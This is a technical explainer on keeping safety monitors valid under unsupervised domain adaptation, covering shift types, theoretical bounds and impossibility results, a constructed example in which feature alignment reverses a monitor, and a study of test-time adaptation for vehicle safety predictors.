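# Keeping safety monitors valid when they are retrained without labels on new domains

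## Safety monitors, domains and retraining without labels

A safety monitor is a model that scores an input, an output or a situation for danger and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. The flag triggers a response, such as a car braking, a moderator reviewing a post or a computer refusing to open a file. Engineers add monitors when they cannot trust the main system to avoid every hazard. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys monitors for robots and vehicles, and describes them as components that check for violations of a safety property and start a corrective action. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) built what they call an "extended binary classifier" for a simulated car. This monitor uses a laser sensor to classify the car's state as safe or unsafe, and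 applies the emergency brake when a crash looks imminent.

A mail filter does work similar to a safety monitor's. Suppose a company trains one on its employees' mail, after its security team has labelled each message as dangerous (a scam, say, or a carrier of malicious software) or harmless. One employee then installs the filter on a home computer. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) uses nearly the same example, with spam in place of dangerous mail. In that example, a filter trained only on professional mail may classify much personal mail as spam, because the content, attachments and senders are different. The office mailbox is the source domain, the setting that supplied the labelled training data. The home mailbox is the target domain, the new setting, which supplies only unlabelled data.

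A monitor's domain can also change even when the monitor is not deployed somewhere new. Terrosi and colleagues point out that the share of crashes a monitor prevents depends on the controller driving the car. As further training improves the controller, fewer hazards arise, but those that remain may be the kinds the monitor handles worst.

Labelling the home mail would show how well the filter works there, but labels are hard to get, partly because dangerous messages are rare. If one message in a thousand is dangerous, someone has to read about 100,000 messages to collect a hundred dangerous ones. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli, 2026) lists the combination of very low error rates and strict labelling budgets as an obstacle to checking classifiers in use. The reader must also be competent to judge which messages are dangerous,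 and the household has no security team. Labels can also arrive late. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) includes a hospital model that predicts death within 14 days, for which the true label does not yet exist when the model makes its prediction. Similarly, the victim of a mail scam may learn of it only from a bank statement.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

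The filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, which its makers intend as the probability that the message is dangerous. It flags every message that scores 0.40 or more. The counts below are invented and describe 500 office messages.

| Score | Dangerous | Harmless | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 72 | 8 | yes |
| 0.40 | 8 | 12 | yes |
| 0.05 | 20 | 380 | no |
| Total | 100 | 400 | |

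The miss rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor passes, here 20 out of 100, or 20%. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that the monitor flags, here 20 (8 plus 12) out of 400, or 5%. The operating point is the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would cut the false-alarm rate to 2% but raise the miss rate to 28%.

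Which of these is better depends on the harm each error does, which is not a statistical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Among 894 patients, the model at the 10% threshold flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, a miss rate of just under 5% and a false-alarm rate of about 36%. That false-alarm rate would be intolerable in a mail filter but may be reasonable before cancer surgery.

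AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random dangerous message scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The table has 100 dangerous and 400 harmless messages, which make 40,000 pairs. Each of the 72 dangerous messages at 0.90 outscores 392 harmless ones and ties with 8, which adds 396 points. Each of the 8 at 0.40 adds 386 points, and each of the 20 at 0.05 adds 190, all from ties. The total is 35,400, so the AUROC is 35,400 / 40,000 = 0.885. A monitor that scores at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

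AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not depend on the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged. In the mailbox, the same division would lower the highest score to 0.009, and the filter would flag nothing.

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the 80 messages that scored 0.90, 72 were dangerous, which is 90%. The other two rows also match (8 of 20 is 40%, and 20 of 400 is 5%), so the filter is perfectly calibrated at the office, which is rare for real models.

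### Three kinds of shift

Here, *x* stands for a message and *y* for its correct label. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) sorts the differences between two domains by which probabilities change and which stay fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), differs between the domains, but the correct label for any given input, described by P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. The home mailbox is full of holiday photographs and parcel notices. A forged parcel notice is a scam in either place, but the filter was trained on hardly any at the office, so its score for one is close to a guess.

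In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, the share of unsafe cases, P(*y*), changes, but unsafe cases and safe cases each look as they did before, so P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. Suppose the new domain has nine times as many harmless messages for each dangerous one as at home, so that 100 dangerous messages arrive among 3,600 harmless ones. The miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the AUROC do not change. But 72 harmless messages now score 0.90 alongside the 72 dangerous ones, so a message with that score is dangerous only half the time.

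In labelling-rule shift, usually called concept shift or concept drift, the same input should get a different label in the target domain, so P(*y* | *x*) changes. The company may treat any request to send money to a private person as dangerous, whereas at home the same request may come from a daughter who needs rent money. Moreno-Torres and colleagues construct an example in which the inputs are numbers clustered around −2 and 2. The positive label applies to numbers above 0 in training but to numbers between −2 and 2 in the new setting. The distribution of inputs does not change, so a plot of the unlabelled data looks the same before and after.

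*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example from content moderation. Human annotators labelled the same 62 pairs of images under five written policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest, which prohibits even a picture of a couple embracing.

Researchers use the terms for these shifts inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one paper that used "covariate shift" for a change in P(*y* | *x*), the reverse of the common meaning, and Ferreira and colleagues use the term for fog, darkness and sensor noise in camera images. The shifts can also occur together. The move from office to home plausibly involves all of them, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues described cases in which the inputs and the rule change together as "so hard that we currently consider them impossible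 to solve". Unlabelled target data cannot show which shift has happened without further assumptions because, as Tasche (2023) observes, different combinations of inputs and labels can fit the same inputs perfectly.

### Adapting without labels

Unsupervised domain adaptation adjusts a model to a target domain using unlabelled target data together with labelled source data, or a model trained on it. Test-time adaptation does this while the model is in use, on the inputs it has to judge. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) distinguishes methods that work on a whole dataset, a single batch or a stream of batches. These methods need the trained model but not the source data, which matters if the company will not release its employees' mail. Most approaches use one of the following ideas, and many combine several.

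One method is to match feature distributions. A neural network first turns a message into features, a list of numbers in an inner layer, and then computes the score from them. During adaptation, the network is trained both to score the labelled office mail correctly and to produce features for home mail that are indistinguishable from those for office mail. In the adversarial version, a second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict from the features which mailbox a message came from, while the feature layers are trained to make those predictions less accurate. Other versions reduce a statistical distance between the two sets of features, such as the difference between their means and variances. Researchers hope that scams in home mail will then have features similar to those of scams in office mail.

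Another family of methods trains on pseudo-labels, the model's own predictions used as if they were true labels. The filter scores the home mail, keeps the messages it is most confident about, trains on them and repeats. Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, so much of the research is about cleaning them. A method may discard uncertain cases, give them less weight, or take a vote among a message's nearest neighbours in feature space. Liang and colleagues also describe a method that computes an average feature vector for each class, weighting every input by its predicted probability of belonging to that class, and then gives each input the label of the nearest average.

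Other methods train models to be confident or consistent. For a score *p*, the entropy −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is greatest at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. Minimising it favours a decision boundary that runs through regions with few examples, which assumes that each class forms a cluster. It also tends to push a score of 0.40 towards 0, although 8 of the 20 office messages with that score were dangerous. A model could reach zero entropy by confidently classifying everything as harmless, so many methods add a term that favours variety in the predicted classes. The usual form of this term pushes predictions towards equal class shares, which is an awkward assumption for a monitor whose unsafe cases are rare. Consistency training instead penalises changes in the model's prediction after a small alteration to the input, such as a different crop of a photograph, or to the network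 itself.

The smallest changes keep the learned weights fixed and re-estimate a few statistics. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both recorded during training. AdaBN replaces these with values from the target domain. Later methods recompute them for each batch or blend the source and target values. The blended mean is (1 − *ρ*)*μ*<sub>source</sub> + *ρμ*<sub>target</sub>, where *ρ* is the weight given to the target data.

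The threshold can also be adjusted. A simple approach is to keep the flagged share constant. The filter flagged 100 of 500 messages at the office, so it would flag 740 of the 3,700 at home, of which at least 640 would be harmless. Estimating the new share of unsafe cases first is more sensible. Liang and colleagues cite a method by Saerens and colleagues that estimates this share from unlabelled data and corrects the scores to fit. In the mailbox, the odds that a message is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, so a score of 0.90 (nine to one) becomes 0.50 (one to one), which matches the observed frequency. The correction is right if only the class share has changed, but it lacks this justification if the rule for what counts as unsafe has changed.

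### Safety intent and four claims of validity

Safety intent is the rule that the people responsible for a monitor set for what counts as unsafe and which errors are tolerable. Sometimes engineers can write this rule into the monitor directly. Ferreira and colleagues give the objective "the robot platform must not collide with a human", which a monitor can check by comparing the braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle. No comparable formula identifies a pedestrian in camera pixels or a scam in a mailbox, so engineers usually convey the rule through labelled examples. Some recent monitors take the rule as text instead. *SingGuard* (2026) presents one with a default list of more than 80 types of risk, which an operator can narrow, extend or replace at the time of use.

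To say that an adapted monitor is still valid may mean any of four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

Validity may mean that the monitor still tends to score unsafe cases in the target domain above safe ones. AUROC on labelled target data measures this ranking. A useful monitor must at least rank cases this way, but it can do so and still have its threshold in the wrong place.

A stronger requirement is that the operating point holds, meaning that the miss rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use stay within the limits the people responsible have set. Checking the miss rate requires labelled unsafe cases, which are the scarcest kind of labelled case.

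Calibration matters when someone acts on the probability, as a surgeon does when deciding whether to operate. A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. The ovarian-tumour model had an AUROC of 0.91 on patients recruited years after those in its training data, yet 23% more of the tumours were malignant than its probabilities implied. Correcting calibration can also shift the operating point. Home messages that scored 0.40 before the correction for label shift score about 0.07 after it. If the threshold stays at 0.40, the monitor no longer flags them, and the miss rate rises from 20% to 28%.

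The remaining claim is that the monitor still applies the intended rule. The other three claims are tested by comparing scores with labels, so the results can mislead unless the labels follow the rule that should hold in the target domain. Suppose the company's security team labelled the home mail by office standards. Measured against those labels, the filter could rank messages perfectly, keep its error rates, give accurate probabilities and even qualify for a certificate (a statistical upper bound on its error), and still hold back the daughter's request for rent.

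## A constructed example in which matching two domains reverses the monitor

The daughter's request for rent causes trouble because the household and the company have different rules. Adaptation without labels can also fail when both have the same rule, because the unlabeled data may not be enough to identify it.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose that half of all office messages come from unknown senders and ask for a payment, while the other half come from known senders and do not ask for one. The security team has labelled the first half dangerous and the second half harmless. In the home mailbox, half the messages are payment requests from people the household knows, and the other half are advertisements from strangers. Two rules fit the office labels perfectly. One labels a message dangerous if it asks for a payment, and the other labels it dangerous if its sender is unknown.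 The two rules give opposite labels to every message in the home mailbox.

Each rule describes a possible world. The two worlds have the same labelled office mail and the same unlabelled home mail, and within each world one rule holds in both places, so the shift is a pure covariate shift. A learning method's only input is this mail, so it produces the same filter in both worlds. The filter classifies each home message correctly in exactly one of the two worlds, so its two error rates on home mail add up to 100%, and at least one of them is 50% or more, however much unlabelled mail is collected.

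Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give a geometric version in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Their inputs are points in a square. The source fills the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, the target fills the other two, and the correct label depends only on whether a point lies in the upper half. A model that keeps only the vertical coordinate can label every point correctly in both domains, while one that keeps only the horizontal coordinate can be perfect on the source but then mislabels every target point. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both domains, so a method that rewards low source error and matching features scores the two models equally.

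In general, target labels are identifiable only if every rule that fits the observed data and the stated assumptions makes the same predictions on the target. If two such rules disagree there, choosing between them requires a further assumption or some target labels. Johansson and colleagues compare this to causal inference, which also depends on assumptions about things nobody observes.

### The Ben-David bound

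Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the guarantee on which much later work rests. It applies to any rule *h* from a chosen class of rules, such as all the rules that a given neural network can express. Leaving out a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the data grow, it reads:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½*d* + *λ*

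Labelled source data give the first term. The second term, ½*d*, measures how far apart the domains are for the chosen class of rules. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. This term involves no labels, and Redko and colleagues explain that engineers can estimate *d* by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better the classifier does, the larger *d* is.

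The last term, *λ*, is the best achievable joint error, meaning the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class attains. Measuring *λ* requires target labels because the sum includes target error. *λ* is large when no rule in the class has low error on both domains, which can happen when the domains define "unsafe" differently, as some collections of abusive posts do.

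To prove the bound, let *h*\* be the rule that attains *λ*. The target error of *h* is at most the rate at which *h* and *h*\* disagree on the target, plus the target error of *h*\*. This disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher on the target than on the source. On the source, it is at most the sum of the source errors of *h* and *h*\*. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

In the mail example, a filter that follows either rule has no source error, and *λ* is zero because in each world one rule is right in both mailboxes. But the two rules always agree at the office and never agree at home, so ½*d* is 1. The bound therefore allows a target error of 100%, which is the error at home of a filter that follows the wrong rule.

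Now suppose an engineer discards the sender and keeps only whether a message asks for a payment. Half the messages in each mailbox do, so *d* falls to zero. If payment requests are what makes mail dangerous, *λ* stays at zero and there is no problem. If unknown senders are what makes it dangerous, *λ* rises to 1. The danger is then as great as before, but it is now in *λ*, which engineers cannot estimate, instead of *d*, which they can. Johansson and colleagues prove in general that limiting a model to rules that use a given set of features never raises *d* and never lowers *λ*.

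### An alignment that reverses every warning

Adversarial feature alignment reduces the two measurable terms by training a network to fit the source labels while keeping the discriminator from telling the domains apart. Its best-known form is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN). A later variant, CDAN, gives the discriminator the features multiplied by the model's predicted class probabilities, so that it can compare the domains class by class, to the extent that those predictions are right. If the discriminator guesses at random, the estimated divergence is near zero, but the procedure does not control *λ*.

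*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which matching the two domains fails as badly as possible. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the target inputs evenly between 1 and 2. In both domains, an input is positive if it lies between −0.5 and 1.5.

In a safety-monitor version of the example, the input is an air temperature in degrees Celsius. Suppose rain freezes on the road between −0.5 and 1.5 degrees, so a road authority wants a warning in that range. It has labelled data from a cold town and wants to use the monitor in a milder one. The alignment adds 1 to every temperature in the cold town and subtracts 1 from every temperature in the mild town, so the resulting feature is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both. A monitor trained on the cold town's labels learns to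 warn when the feature is above 0.5.

| Town | Temperature | Correct label | Feature | Aligned monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold (source) | −1 to −0.5 | safe | 0 to 0.5 | silent |
| Cold (source) | −0.5 to 0 | unsafe | 0.5 to 1 | warns |
| Mild (target) | 1 to 1.5 | unsafe | 0 to 0.5 | silent |
| Mild (target) | 1.5 to 2 | safe | 0.5 to 1 | warns |

The monitor makes no mistakes in the cold town. In the mild town it misses every unsafe case and flags every safe one, although the authority's safety intent never changed. The available indicators don't reveal this failure, because source error is zero, the features match exactly, and the monitor flags half the cases in both towns. A drift alarm that compared features or flag rates would not go off.

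No other classifier built on this feature would do better overall, because any prediction for a given feature value is right in one town and wrong in the other. The source and target errors of every such classifier therefore sum to 1, so lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

Leaving the monitor unchanged would have been safer. A monitor that had learned to warn above −0.5 degrees would warn all the time in the mild town. Half of its warnings would be false, but it would never fail to warn when it should.

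If the map subtracted each mild-town temperature from 2, instead of subtracting 1 from it, the feature would still run evenly from 0 to 1, and the same monitor would be right in both towns. Both maps achieve zero source error and zero divergence, so the training objective does not favor the correct one, and the method still has the identification problem it was meant to solve.

The Ben-David bound still holds after the alignment, but it is no longer useful. One rule was right in both towns before the alignment, so *λ* was 0. Now *λ* is 1, and the bound allows a target error of 100%. This happens because the map merges inputs with different correct labels. A feature value of 0.75 stands for −0.25 degrees in the cold town, which is unsafe, and for 1.75 degrees in the mild town, which is safe. The alignment has created a labelling-rule shift among the features, although there was none among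 the inputs. As Johansson and colleagues point out, covariate shift is guaranteed to still hold after such a map only if the map is invertible, meaning that no two inputs share a feature value. Zhao and colleagues prove an alternative bound that replaces *λ* with the average difference between the two domains' correct rules. Their bound makes the cause of failure easier to see, but that difference can't be measured without target labels either.

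This contrived example shows that matching can reverse the monitor, but not how often that happens. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that alignment has worked in many applications, which suggests that it often finds the right match in real data. They also cite its reported failure in moving from MNIST (handwritten digits) to SVHN (photographed house numbers). Someone with no target labels cannot tell whether alignment has worked or failed in their own case.

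### When unsafe cases become more common

In the temperature example, matching the domains reverses the monitor only if the network happens to find the wrong map. But when the share of unsafe cases differs between the domains, perfect alignment causes errors whichever map the network finds.

The monitor computes its flag from the features, so if the features have the same distribution in both domains, it flags the same share of inputs in both. Suppose 1% of source cases are unsafe and the monitor is perfect there, so it flags 1%. If 10% of target cases are unsafe, it still flags only 1% of target cases. If every one of those flags is correct, the monitor misses 90% of the unsafe target cases, and otherwise it misses more.

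In general, if the unsafe share rises from *a* to *b*, a monitor that is perfect on the source misses at least 1 − *a*/*b* of the unsafe target cases. If the share falls, the extra flags are on safe cases. For example, if it falls from 10% to 1%, the monitor flags 10% of the target, and at least nine in ten of those flags are false. Much of this error is not visible in the accuracy figure. In the first case, the monitor could be 91% accurate on the target, which might be mistaken for success.

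Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let *D*<sub>labels</sub> be this distance between the label shares of the two domains, and *D*<sub>features</sub> the distance between their features. Whenever *D*<sub>labels</sub> is at least as large as *D*<sub>features</sub>,

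source error + target error ≥ ½ (*D*<sub>labels</sub> − *D*<sub>features</sub>)²

The distance between the true label distributions in the source and target domains is at most the sum of three distances: between the true source labels and the monitor's source predictions, between its source and target predictions, and between its target predictions and the true target labels. The first and third are each at most the square root of the monitor's error in that domain. The second is at most *D*<sub>features</sub>, because the monitor computes its predictions from the features. If the label shares differ greatly and the features match, the monitor's errors must therefore be large enough to account for the difference.

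For shares of 1% and 10%, *D*<sub>labels</sub> is about 0.18, so perfect alignment forces a combined error of at least 1.6%. Counting flags gave 9%, so the general bound is loose here. In the temperature example, half the cases in each town are unsafe, so the lower bound is 0 even though the true combined error is 1. The bound is still useful because it holds for any amount of data and applies even if each domain has its own feature network. It implies that a monitor without errors needs features that differ between the domains at least as much as the label shares do.

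Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the result to more than two classes and to CDAN. They call methods that align features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ between domains. The phrase is strong, since these methods often improve accuracy, but the criticism matters for monitors because unsafe cases are rare and a new setting can easily have several times as many. Changed prevalence also does damage without any alignment, as happens with safety probes for language models.

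To test for this effect, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to transfer digit recognition between MNIST, SVHN and USPS, another set of handwritten digits. The digits occur in different proportions in the three datasets. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose steeply in fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept improving. The decline is consistent with the theory, though overtraining might also produce it for other reasons. Whatever the cause, finding the best point to stop training requires measuring target accuracy, which requires target labels.

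### Impossibility theorems

A cleverer algorithm cannot always avoid these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions that might make adaptation possible: the unlabelled inputs of the two domains are similar (small *d*), some rule in the class does well in both (small *λ*), and the shift is a covariate shift. By the Ben-David bound, the first two together are enough. Covariate shift with only one of them is not. As Redko and colleagues state the theorems, for any algorithm and any amount of source and unlabelled target data, some labelling of the target satisfies the two remaining assumptions but gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%, with a probability of at least one half.

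Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it constrains only inputs that occur in both domains. In one of the constructions, source and target points alternate along a line, for example with 50 target points on the even numbers from 0 to 98 and 50 source points on the odd numbers from 1 to 99. All source points are safe and all target points are unsafe. Covariate shift holds because no input has two different labels. The class contains every rule that flags the numbers below some threshold. Any stretch of the line holds almost equal numbers of source and target points, so ½*d* is only 0.02. But a monitor trained on the source learns to flag nothing, so it misses every target case, and *λ* accounts for the remaining 0.98 of its target error.

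A common remedy is to reweight the source data so that examples resembling the target count for more. Ben David and colleagues show that this can make a model succeed on one task and fail on another, even when the training data are the same for both. In a version of their example, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are unsafe except those from 0.7 to 0.9. The target covers only 0.9 to 1. A monitor that flags everything below a threshold does best on the source with a threshold of 0.7, which passes every target input. Reweighting moves the threshold to 1, so the monitor flags every target input. These flags are all correct if the target follows the source's rule, but all wrong if the rule has changed so that these inputs are now safe.

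Even when the source and target inputs overlap, the amount of data required can be impractically large. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* (2012), considered a problem in which the target is either all safe or all unsafe, and every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. Up to half of the source may still lie outside the target and carry the opposite label. One labelled target image would show whether the target is safe. Without one, an algorithm needs inputs that appear in both the labelled source sample and the unlabelled target sample, which becomes likely only when the samples are about as large as the square root of the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, guaranteeing at most 10% error with 90% confidence would take more than 800 trillion examples.

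### Assumptions that make adaptation work

These theorems concern the worst labelling that fits the data, but real domains are not chosen by an adversary. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, study the average case. They start from a prior, which gives a probability to each combination of source, target and labelling rule. Difficulty depends on *U*, the average uncertainty, in bits, about a target label after the learner has seen all the data. With two classes, no learner's expected error is below *U*²/4 + *e*², where *e* is the error of the best possible learner. In the mail example, if both worlds are equally likely, *U* is one bit and *e* is 50%, so the bound is 50% and guessing is optimal. An engineer who is 90% sure that payment requests are the danger can expect an error of 10% from following that rule, but this is an average over a 90% chance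 of being entirely right and a 10% chance of being entirely wrong.

The right prior can even make adaptation succeed when the source and target don't overlap. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the source and target are two separate line segments, and the boundary between the classes always passes through the midpoint of the target segment. A single labelled source point shows which side is positive, and unlabelled target data show where the midpoint is. The problem is easy, but it looks hard or hopeless by all the standard measures of distance between domains. For a monitor, however, using this prior means assuming in advance that exactly half of the target is unsafe, and someone would have to justify that assumption.

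A more familiar assumption is overlap, which means that every target input has a reasonable chance of occurring in the source. If overlap holds and the correct labels have not changed, weighting each source example by its frequency in the target relative to the source gives a sound estimate of target error, though the estimate becomes erratic when some weights are very large. The source must cover the target but need not match it, so common measures of the distance between domains can mislead. Johansson and colleagues show a pair of domains with full coverage whose measured distance is larger than that of a pair with poor coverage.

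Overlap concerns only the inputs, so unlabelled data can provide some evidence about it. This evidence is poor in high dimensions, because hardly any photograph or message occurs twice. Full overlap also becomes less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Unlabelled data does not test the other half of the assumption, that the labels have not changed.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues introduced generalised label shift, which assumes that the features of unsafe cases have the same distribution in both domains, and that the features of safe cases do too. The share of unsafe cases may change, and the raw inputs may look quite different. Any monitor built on such features has exactly the same miss rate and false-alarm rate in both domains, because each rate depends on only one class. Its error in either domain is at most the larger of these two rates.

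This suggests that alignment would work better if the source classes were first reweighted to the shares expected in the target. If unsafe cases rise from 1% of the source to 10% of the target, each unsafe source case counts ten times and each safe one about 0.91 times. Versions of DANN, CDAN and a third method modified in this way reportedly outperformed the originals, with very large gains where class shares differed most.

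The new shares can be estimated from the monitor's own flags. The office filter in the previous section had a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If *b* is the unsafe share of mail at home, the filter should flag a fraction 0.80*b* + 0.05(1 − *b*) of that mail. A flag rate of 12.5% therefore implies that *b* is 10%.

Unlabelled data can refute this assumption but not confirm it. Whatever the value of *b*, the filter should flag between 5% and 80% of the mail, so a flag rate of 2% in a large sample would show that something else had changed. A flag rate of 12.5% is within that range, but it also fits a mailbox in which 20% of messages are still dangerous and the detection rate has fallen to 42.5%. The temperature monitor passes the test as well. It warns half the time in the mild town, so the estimate that half the cases there are unsafe is correct, even though every warning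 is wrong. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that matching the reweighted features is enough if each class occupies its own region of feature space, and the same region in both domains. That condition rules out the reversal, but checking it also requires target labels.

Recent work has identified more assumptions that are sufficient, but some assumption is still needed. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) allows the appearance of each class to change, as long as the change belongs to a specified family. It also requires that every class occur in the target and that no class's source distribution be a weighted sum of the others.

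*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) studies the case where one group is missing from the source data. For example, if a monitor's labelled night-time examples are all safe, the missing group is unsafe cases at night. The labels are identifiable if some region of night-time inputs contains only safe cases. An expert might know of such a region, but the unlabelled data do not show where it is.

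Having several labelled source domains helps more. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) proves that the target's labelling is identifiable, under further conditions, if the relevant features of each class vary across all domains within a limited family that can be learned from the labelled domains. Engineers can partly test this assumption by treating one labelled domain as the target, adapting to it without its labels, and then using those labels to count the errors. Failing this test would be a good reason not to deploy the method. If the method passes, the assumption held for that domain, but the new domain may still fall outside the family.

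## A safety predictor for camera-driven vehicles that improved without labels

Darkening a photograph of a car on a race track doesn't change whether the car is on the track, so the photograph should keep the same safety label. This assumption comes from knowledge of cameras, not from the unlabelled data, and it can be enough to adapt a monitor. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025, since revised) relied on it, and for one of the paper's three vehicles it removed most of the misses on unfamiliar images.

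The monitor is meant to warn of danger in advance. One neural network steers the vehicle from camera images. A second, the forecaster, uses recent images and steering commands to predict the image the camera will record some steps later. A third, the evaluator, classifies the vehicle in that predicted image as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained the evaluator on labelled camera images, but forecasts look different because the forecaster's small errors build up as it predicts further ahead. The camera images are therefore the source domain and the forecasts are the target domain, even though the vehicle has not entered a new environment.

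The racing car, seen from above, is safe while it stays on the track. The cart pole is a cart that balances a hinged pole, and it is safe while the pole leans by no more than 6 degrees. The donkey car is a small self-driving model car that must keep to the right-hand lane. A simulator can label its camera images automatically because it tracks the car's position. A forecast has no true position to check against, so a person has to look at it.

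### Adapting to one image at a time

The researchers adapted the evaluator with MEMO (marginal entropy minimisation with one test point), a method introduced in *MEMO: Test Time Robustness via Adaptation and Augmentation* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021). For each image, the method makes several randomly altered copies, has the evaluator score them all, and averages the scores. It updates the evaluator's weights with one gradient step to lower the entropy of that average. The adjusted evaluator then scores the original image, and that score decides the verdict.

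Suppose the evaluator gives a forecast a 0.45 probability of being unsafe, just under a threshold of 0.5, and gives four altered copies 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The average over the copies is 0.65, and its entropy in bits is

−0.65 log₂ 0.65 − 0.35 log₂ 0.35 ≈ 0.93

The maximum entropy for two classes is 1. If the gradient step moves the copies to 0.93, 0.86, 0.71 and 0.42, their average becomes 0.73 and the entropy falls to 0.84. The same step might raise the original image from 0.45 to 0.56, and the monitor would then flag a danger it would otherwise have missed.

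The method averages the copies' scores before taking the entropy, so it rewards agreement as well as confidence. Two copies that score 0.99 and 0.01 each have almost no entropy, but their average, 0.5, has the maximum of 1 bit. *R-TPT* (2025) splits the entropy of the average into the average entropy of the copies and a measure of how much they disagree. In this example, these are about 0.08 and 0.92 bits.

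Nothing in this calculation shows which verdict is right. An average of 0.35 has the same entropy as one of 0.65, and the step would then push towards "safe". The gradient formula in *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) makes this precise. With two classes, the push on copy *j* is proportional to

*p*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*j*</sub>) log(*p̄* / (1 − *p̄*))

where *p*<sub>*j*</sub> is that copy's score and *p̄* is the average. The direction depends only on which side of 0.5 the average lies, so even the copy at 0.3 gets a push towards "unsafe". Undecided copies get the strongest push and certain ones almost none. MEMO can correct a wrong verdict on the original image if the copies lean the right way on average, but if they lean the wrong way it makes the error more confident.

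It also matters whether the evaluator returns to its original weights after each image. In the original method, Zhang and colleagues adapt to each input independently, so the weights do reset. When they let the changes accumulate in preliminary experiments, the model tended to end up giving every input the same label with full confidence. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin call their procedure "per-sample" and write each update as a step from the same starting weights, which implies a reset. But they also describe the evaluator as adapting continuously, so an engineer copying the method should check the code.

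### Fewer misses, mostly on the racing car

For the test, the researchers hand-labelled 500 strongly distorted forecasts. They also tested the evaluator on normal images and on a mixed set of 500 distorted and undistorted forecasts. They count "safe" as the positive class, so a "false positive" is an unsafe state that the evaluator classifies as safe, and the false-positive rate is the miss rate. F1 combines the share of "safe" verdicts that are correct with the share of safe images that the evaluator classifies as safe. All figures are percentages.

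| Vehicle | Images | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | normal | 0.42 | 0.62 | 99.56 | 97.13 |
| Racing car | shifted | 52.78 | 7.07 | 63.94 | 81.65 |
| Racing car | mixed | 23.53 | 4.37 | 78.23 | 91.34 |
| Cart pole | normal | 0.53 | 1.34 | 99.66 | 99.06 |
| Cart pole | shifted | 21.51 | 16.72 | 67.21 | 76.52 |
| Cart pole | mixed | 9.88 | 10.03 | 91.05 | 96.62 |
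| Donkey car | normal | 2.69 | 3.21 | 96.20 | 96.05 |
| Donkey car | shifted | 18.25 | 9.15 | 93.03 | 94.14 |
| Donkey car | mixed | 6.05 | 5.42 | 94.43 | 95.97 |

On shifted racing-car images, the unadapted evaluator judged more than half of the unsafe states safe, while the adapted one did so for about one in fourteen. With several hundred test images, chance cannot explain a difference that large. Adaptation halved the donkey car's miss rate on shifted images but lowered the cart pole's by less than five percentage points, or about a dozen images if half of the 500 were unsafe. The miss rate did not improve on the mixed cart-pole set, and it more than doubled on normal cart-pole images, though from a very low level.

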